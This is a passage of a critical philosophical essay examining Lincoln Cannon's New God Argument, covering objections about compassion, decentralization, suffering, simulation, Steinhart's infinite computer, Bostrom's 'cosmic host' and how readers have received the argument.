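The survival argument has some merit. Suppose a million people each own the planet-destroying weapon, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The civilization then has only about a 37% chance of lasting the year. Something would clearly have to change, but compassion isn't obviously the answer. Making the average person much kinder would not help if a few people stayed murderous. Restricting access to the weapon, watching everyone who might build it, or finding a defense would deal with those few more directly.

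Deterrence might also protect a civilization without benevolence. Cannon wrote in 2010 that we had lived for decades without a practical defense against nuclear weapons. He credited benevolence, though he granted that self-interest surely encourages it. But governments that threaten each other with retaliation can avoid nuclear war without any goodwill. Deterrence becomes less reliable as more people get the weapons, and it fails against anyone willing to die, so Cannon can fairly doubt that it would protect a highly decentralized civilization forever. Surveillance could cover those cases. A single authority watching everyone would be a singleton, which Cannon's premise already allows for. But if many independent groups watched one another, power would stay decentralized and the civilization might survive with no more compassion than we have.

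Cannon's main answer is that by compassion he means a "capacity to refrain from thwarting or to assist with achieving goals", as he defined it in 2019, rather than a feeling. That year he also told a friend who raised a similar worry that compassion is the effect in his argument, not the cause. He argues that growing decentralized power raises the risk that everyone poses to everyone else, which pushes them to cooperate, and that cooperation at its limit is practically indistinguishable from compassion. He repeats this last point in version 4.0.

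This makes the inference easier to accept, but it also weakens the conclusion. Groups that leave each other alone only because they fear retaliation would count as compassionate to some degree. The word "capacity" is also a problem if taken literally, because a tyrant who gains power gains the capacity to help people even if he never uses it. Cannon presumably means what a civilization actually does. Even then, cooperation based on mutual risk can look like compassion, but a merely cautious civilization might stop helping once it became far stronger than the other, while a compassionate one would continue.

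In *Evil Gods Will Rise and Fall They Must*, Cannon (2013) calls benevolence a probabilistic generalization and says that evil superintelligences may sometimes arise as exceptions. He therefore recommends technological countermeasures as well as compassionate education. This is sensible, but he thereby concedes that compassion may not be enough for survival.

The Decentralization Assumption also needs support. In *Why Decentralization Is Essential to Human Thriving*, Cannon (2021) argues that decentralizing power, meaning any ability or influence that can serve good or evil, makes a thriving future more probable. This would give us a good reason to work for decentralization, but it doesn't show that decentralization is likely. The survival argument even gives a reason to expect centralization instead. If spreading destructive power is as dangerous as Cannon says, many civilizations that spread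 it will destroy themselves, leaving a larger share of singletons among the survivors.

### Compassion toward created beings

Wójtowicz also asks whom superhumans would be compassionate toward. It could be one another, animals or artificial intelligences. The New God Argument works only if their compassion includes us, since the creators of our world might be considerate to their equals and still treat us as laboratory animals.

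Cannon's reasoning about power does not apply to people who run a simulation. They can watch everything in it, change its laws and switch it off, while we can do nothing to them. No mutual risk gives them a reason to cooperate. Cannon wrote in 2019 that when one intelligence is much more powerful than another, it is very hard or even impossible to predict whether the stronger one will cooperate or conquer. By that standard, we cannot reliably predict how our creators would treat us.

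Cannon was earlier attracted to a view centered on this inequality. In *Is God a Subtle Singleton?*, Cannon (2009) combined two of Bostrom's papers to imagine God as a superintelligence that computes worlds, enforces a few background conditions and remains almost undetectable to the people inside. He thought such ideas might improve the New God Argument. In version 4.0 of the argument, however, a singleton is one of the "failure scenarios". The two positions are compatible if the creators share power among themselves and together hold all power over us, but then decentralization among them doesn't protect us.

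Only the third Charity Argument and version 3.0 addressed created beings. Cannon now describes all the earlier versions as weaker special cases of the current one, version 4.0. That is hard to accept for these two, because their conclusions were about how creators treat *us*, while the conclusion of version 4.0 is only that superhuman civilizations would be more compassionate than we are. The stronger conclusion of version 3.0 depends on the assumption that creators will cultivate compassion through contact with their creations, which is most of what the argument was meant to show.

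In 2019 Cannon did suggest a motive that connects the two cases. Creating people who can become creators themselves may spread power and so reduce the danger of conquest. This would give creators a reason to let us develop and perhaps to help us. But Bostrom gives a competing reason to stop a simulation before its inhabitants become posthuman: simulating them might require too much computing power.

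### The argument from suffering

The world is evidence of how our creators treat us, and much of that evidence looks bad. Killian's 2016 critique used suffering as an argument against Cannon's compassionate creators. The objection is harder to answer for simulators, who could intervene at any moment, than for terraformers, who might have seeded the Earth and left.

Suffering also creates a conflict between the two halves of the New God Argument. The more compassionate Cannon's superhumans are, the more likely they are to refuse to create people who will suffer, which weakens the Fecundity Assumption. Bostrom points out that creating a human race isn't clearly immoral, since we tend to think it very good that ours exists.

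Decentralized power would make it hard to enforce a ban on creating worlds with as much suffering as ours, which helps Cannon explain why such worlds would exist despite moral objections. But it also creates a selection effect that weakens his case for benevolent creators. If most superhumans refuse to make such worlds and a minority makes them anyway, then that minority made ours. The creators of our world might not be much more compassionate than we are, even if their civilization is on average.

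Cannon answered in 2019 that the only ethical explanations he can see for deliberately creating a world like ours depend on genuine creativity, which requires genuine risk. He wrote that he would become an atheist again if he became convinced that someone could bring about a perfect final state for everyone. His answer gives creators a possible reason to make a world in which things can go badly wrong, but it doesn't explain why the risks had to be as large as they are, or why so much of the harm falls on infants and animals, who have little chance to create anything. Bostrom mentions a solution in which nobody has ever suffered and all our memories of suffering are false. He calls it far-fetched and notes that people can take it seriously only when they are not in pain.

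## From a compassionate creator to faith in God, and how readers have responded

The God Conclusion combines the results of the Compassion Argument, that superhuman civilizations would probably be more compassionate than we are, and the Creation Argument, that a superhuman civilization probably created our world. Wójtowicz points out that the word "God" appears in the name of this step but not in the conclusion itself. Cannon introduces God afterwards, outside the formal deduction. In the version Wójtowicz examined, Cannon wrote that a compassionate creator "may qualify as God in some religions", so trust in our superhuman potential may entail faith in God. In version 4.0, he refers more briefly to "that which may qualify as God". Whether the argument supports faith in God therefore depends on what a religion requires a god to be.

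### The God of the argument

At Sunstone in 2008, Cannon and his co-presenters spoke of the God of Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism. Smith taught that God "was once as we are now, and is an exalted man", and told his followers that they had to learn to be gods themselves, as all gods had done before them. The presenters said they were not concerned with an all-powerful creator who makes the world from nothing, and that some people would call them as atheistic on that point as Richard Dawkins, the biologist who wrote *The God Delusion*.

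In *What Is Mormon Transhumanism?*, Cannon (2015) describes the worldview behind this teaching. In this worldview, everything is material, including minds, and God has a body. God organized our world out of chaos under laws that already existed, but did not create matter. God became God, as others had before.

A superhuman civilization could fit this description much more easily than it could fit most Christian theology's description of God. Cannon also claims support from theosis, the doctrine that human beings should become as God. In his reply to Wójtowicz, he says the doctrine survives as exaltation in Mormonism and as divinization in Catholicism. But the two differ on whether God was always God. Catholics teach that people can come to share in God's life, but they also believe that God is eternal and made everything else, so they would not accept that God began as something less than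 God.

The 2008 presentation ended with a long quotation from Dawkins, who thinks that godlike aliens very probably exist but says they would not be gods, because they would have evolved from simpler beginnings. The presenters answered that Mormons use the word "God" for beings with that kind of history. Dawkins and Cannon could therefore agree on every fact about such beings and still disagree about whether to call them gods.

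The name "God" matters more if it is supposed to justify worship or trust. Cannon said in 2008 that a God worthy of worship deserves respect, emulation and friendship, and does not command groveling. In 2025 he acknowledged that he still needed to explain in secular terms why compassionate creators deserve to be called God. He listed their creative superiority, ethical authority and greater knowledge. Anyone who could make our world would presumably have the creative ability and the knowledge, but ethical authority is harder to establish. A civilization only slightly kinder than ours would satisfy the God Conclusion, but the Mormon scripture Cannon cited in 2015 tells people to be perfect like God.

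### Joining the two conclusions

Wójtowicz finds the God Conclusion valid as long as "probably" means more than 50%. That is correct for the conclusion as written, which only lists two probable claims. Faith in a compassionate creator requires the stronger claim that the same civilization is compassionate and made our world. The presenters drew this stronger conclusion in 2008, saying that an advanced civilization more benevolent than ours probably created our world.

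Two claims can each be probable without being probable together, as with survival and creation in the Creation Argument. If someone gives each claim a credence of 0.6, their credence that both are true could range from 0.2 to 0.6, depending on how the claims are related. It is guaranteed to exceed 0.5 only if the two separate credences add up to more than 1.5, as they do at 0.76 each.

Cannon can fairly answer that both claims rely on the Courage Assumption, so they tend to be true or false together, which raises the probability that both are true. But compassion conflicts with creating a world with so much suffering, which could lower that probability.

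The argument also moves from a claim about superhuman civilizations in general to a claim about the one that made us. Suppose that 90 out of 100 superhuman civilizations are more compassionate than we are, and that each of them creates 10 worlds like ours. The other 10 have fewer scruples and create 1,000 each. The compassionate civilizations make 900 worlds and the others make 10,000, so only about 8% of created worlds have compassionate creators. The numbers are invented, but they show that the Compassion Argument could be right about nearly all superhuman civilizations and still be wrong about ours. Cannon would need to show that compassionate civilizations create at least a comparable number of worlds like ours.

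### Can trust in the future support a belief about the past?

In his 2016 critique, Killian accused Cannon of making an unwarranted assumption. Cannon grants in version 4.0 that the Courage Assumption may be false, but says that as long as we do not know that it is, we may have reasons to trust it, "even to make it true".

The 2008 presentation illustrated this with the example of an asteroid that would destroy all life on Earth in five years. Some people would despair, but most would start building something to destroy or deflect it. Likewise, someone who trusts that the materials at a dock can become a ship may build one. A person optimistic enough to make a phone call has a better chance of winning someone's love. In 2015 Cannon cited the pragmatist philosophers William James and Ferdinand Schiller in support.

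These examples are better reasons for acting than for believing. If a mission to deflect the asteroid had a 5% chance of success, it would still be worth launching, and the engineers could do their best while expecting to fail. Cannon sometimes claims only that we may have reasons to "behave as if" the assumption is true, as he wrote in 2015. But the Creation Argument depends on the belief that we probably will survive. Some people may be unable to make the effort without that belief, and for them Cannon's defense is stronger. He also warned in 2008 that complacency may be as dangerous as hopelessness.

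The harder problem is that the New God Argument uses this trust to support a belief about our origin, which our efforts cannot change. Suppose a disease has a mild and a severe strain, and nearly everyone who recovers had the mild one. A patient decides to trust that she will recover, because hope will help her keep up the treatment. She should not conclude that she caught the mild strain, because her hope has no effect on which strain she has. And if hope can help people recover from the severe strain, recovery is weaker evidence of having had the mild one. Similarly, the more our survival depends on our own trust and effort, the weaker it is as evidence about whether earlier civilizations survived.

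Cannon could answer that earlier civilizations faced the same choice, so our decision to work for survival is some evidence that they did too. This is reasonable, but the evidence comes from a single civilization that has not yet succeeded, and it is equally compatible with pessimism about survival.

Cannon could also be defended with James's argument that we have a right to believe what we hope when evidence cannot settle an important question and we cannot avoid choosing. James applied this to religion, so it can cover beliefs that our efforts do not make true. However, a right to believe does not oblige anyone to believe, and Cannon says that those who trust in our superhuman potential *should* also trust in a creator.

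That "should" has to come from consistency, which a reader can also achieve by giving up a premise. Cannon writes that atheism may entail distrust in our "compassionate and creative superhuman potential". This is true of an atheist who decides that we probably will not create many worlds. But on Eggleston's reasoning, an atheist who thinks we are the first civilization can trust in that potential without believing in a creator.

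### The charge of circularity

Killian objected, as Wójtowicz did, that superhumanity cannot be both our descendant and our creator. Cannon's distinction between earlier and later civilizations answers this objection. Cannon calls the pattern "generational recursion" and has said that he should explain it in more detail.

Wójtowicz also argues that the reasoning is pointless because, if superhumanity is God, the first assumption already implies that God exists. He rewrites that assumption as "Humanity will not become extinct before evolving into God". But the assumption implies only that there will be gods in the future. It leaves open whether any existed before us and made our world, which is the question the Creation Argument is meant to answer. His rewording does show how much religious content a Mormon can find in the first assumption of an argument written for atheists.

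If our creators were once like us, and had creators who were once like them, this chain either has a first member or goes back forever. A first civilization would have evolved in a world that nobody made. If its members had accepted the New God Argument, they would have believed in a creator who did not exist. One mistaken civilization among many only slightly weakens an argument about probabilities. Smith's teaching suggests a chain with no beginning, but even an endless chain would not explain why any worlds or gods exist.

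### Steinhart's infinite computer

The philosopher Eric Steinhart takes up this last question for simulations in *Theological Implications of the Simulation Argument* (2010). He reasons that if a deeper civilization simulates our universe, a still deeper one probably simulates that civilization's universe. Any particular number of levels would be arbitrary, so he supposes that the levels never end. He then adapts an argument from Leibniz, who imagined a geometry book that people had always copied from an earlier copy. Although each copy explains the next, none explains why such books exist. In Steinhart's version, the best explanation for the endless series of finite computers is an infinite computer that supports them all.

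For Steinhart, only this infinite computer is God, and the designer of our universe is "just a deeper civilization". He finds this view closer to Neoplatonism, an ancient philosophy in which all reality flows from a single source through levels of decreasing perfection, than to Christian belief in a creator. He also imagines simulators reviving us after death, one level deeper each time. They would probably have created us because they find complexity, knowledge and drama interesting, a less comforting motive than the compassion in Cannon's argument.

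Steinhart says he is not interested in how strong the simulation argument is, and he concludes more from it than it supports. Even if almost everyone lives in a simulation, a few unsimulated civilizations could be running all the simulations. The limits on computing power that Bostrom describes also count against an endless series of simulation levels.

Still, Steinhart's distinction raises a question for Cannon, whose God would be only one member of the series. Steinhart wants God to explain why anything exists, while Cannon wants a God we can grow to resemble. Cannon doesn't need God to explain why matter exists, because Mormons believe that God did not create it.

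### Bostrom on religion and the "cosmic host"

Bostrom has always kept more distance from theology. In 2003 he drew what he called loose analogies between simulators and gods, based on the simulators' power over the world they made, and he considered an afterlife a real possibility. But simulators could be entirely natural beings, and all except those at the fundamental level of reality would themselves be subject to more powerful simulators.

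In the 2025 FAQ, Bostrom says that the simulation hypothesis implies neither the existence nor the non-existence of an all-knowing, all-good and all-powerful God. Simulators would obey the laws of nature at their own level and might well be finite, and an infinite God might have created them all. Bostrom also mentions philosophers who defend the traditional God by suggesting that, if our world is simulated, earthquakes and diseases may result from the simulators' free choices, and the world God made may contain no such evils. This defense would be awkward for Cannon because it blames these evils on the simulators, whom he calls God.

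Bostrom (2024) goes further in a draft titled *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, arguing that there probably exists a "cosmic host", one or more powerful beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be simulators, galactic civilizations, superintelligences or gods. He thinks a host is probable because one could exist in many ways: we may live in a simulation, the universe may be so large that it contains advanced civilizations somewhere, there may be many universes, religious believers may be right, or we may create the host ourselves. He suggests that the host may have norms, and that we have moral and self-interested reasons to build superintelligent AI that respects them.

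Cannon (2024), in *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation*, responded that the cosmic host is God. He reproduced Bostrom's five conclusions with "God" in place of "cosmic host". Although Bostrom is not religious, as far as Cannon knows, Cannon called him more generous toward theism than Cannon himself is, because Bostrom allows for supernatural members of the host. Cannon considers belief in the supernatural incoherent.

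The substitution makes Bostrom's claim sound closer to Cannon's than it is. A host could exist in many ways, most of which would not make it our creator. A civilization in a distant part of an infinite universe would count as a host even if it could never reach us. Cannon says that Bostrom's superhuman intelligence is not "inconsequentially far away", but Bostrom allows that some regions may be physically inaccessible to every member of the host. Its members might also be in conflict with one another, and benevolence is only one of the reasons he gives for why they might care about us. The draft therefore supports the existence of superhuman intelligence somewhere much more strongly than it supports a compassionate creator. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions even the more modest claim, arguing that Bostrom's assumptions about the motives of aliens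 and superintelligences need better grounding.

### Who has taken up the argument

Cannon presented his response at a colloquium in December 2024. Mindplex's *Nick Bostrom on superintelligent AI and the cosmic host* (2024), by one of the colloquium's organizers, agrees with him that the host is a natural God. It also suggests that a future superintelligence could act in the present through loops in time, so that the beings we create would create us. This would remove the need for an earlier civilization, but it would also make the argument circular in the way Cannon denies. There is no evidence that such loops exist.

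In 2015, Cannon called the argument popular among Mormon transhumanists, and his author biography on the association's website calls it popular among religious transhumanists in general. Both descriptions come from Cannon or the association he co-founded, so they are weak evidence of wider influence. The association is small, so the argument could be popular there and almost unknown elsewhere.

It is harder to tell how far the argument has persuaded the secular atheists Cannon and West wrote it for. Killian's critique, published on a transhumanist site, shows that it met resistance. In 2015 Cannon cited polls suggesting that about half of transhumanists were atheist or agnostic, down about 15% in a decade. He suggested two possible reasons: hopes such as simulating our evolutionary history may be incompatible with atheism, and some transhumanists were tired of hostility to religion. The polls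 cannot separate these explanations. Bostrom tells of a lifelong atheist who became an agnostic "on the spot" after hearing the simulation argument. Cannon hoped for this kind of change, though in this case Bostrom's argument alone prompted it, and the person became agnostic rather than religious.

Not all Mormon readers have welcomed the idea either. In *Still Insane for Believing the Simulation Hypothesis*, Cannon (2019) quotes the Mormon philosopher Blake Ostler, who said on a podcast that people who believe we live in a simulation have "serious problems in assessing reality". Ostler compared the belief to thinking one is a brain in a vat, and called it meaningless because no evidence could prove or disprove it.

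Cannon replied that a computed world need not be less real than any other. He conceded that nobody can directly disprove the general simulation hypothesis, but said that scientists can test some specific versions of it. Ostler is wrong that no evidence could support the hypothesis, since, as Bostrom points out, simulators could open a window in front of us and announce themselves. Ostler's comparison to the brain-in-a-vat problem also overlooks that Bostrom starts by trusting what we observe about technology, whereas that problem starts by doubting our senses. Ostler's criticism doesn't address whether someone might have created our world by means other than simulation.

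Cannon answered Ostler's charge that the simulation hypothesis is empty with his own history. He had lost his faith in God, and the hypothesis started him on the line of thought that restored it. He wrote that without the hypothesis he might not have remained a member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. His experience is good evidence that the idea can matter in a person's life, but it doesn't bear on whether the idea is true.

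Among academic readers, Steinhart and Bostrom discuss simulation and religion without assessing Cannon's argument, while Wójtowicz examines it in detail. He finds many deficiencies and says its merits are hard to name, though he suggests they may include its originality and its "pioneering attempt" to bring transhumanist ideas into the philosophy of religion. Cannon's reply treats these remarks as recognition of the argument's merits and says that Wójtowicz affirms its logical structure. This reading is generous, because Wójtowicz accepts the logic only with an added assumption about the word "probably" and says the reasoning about our creation belongs more to science fiction than to science.
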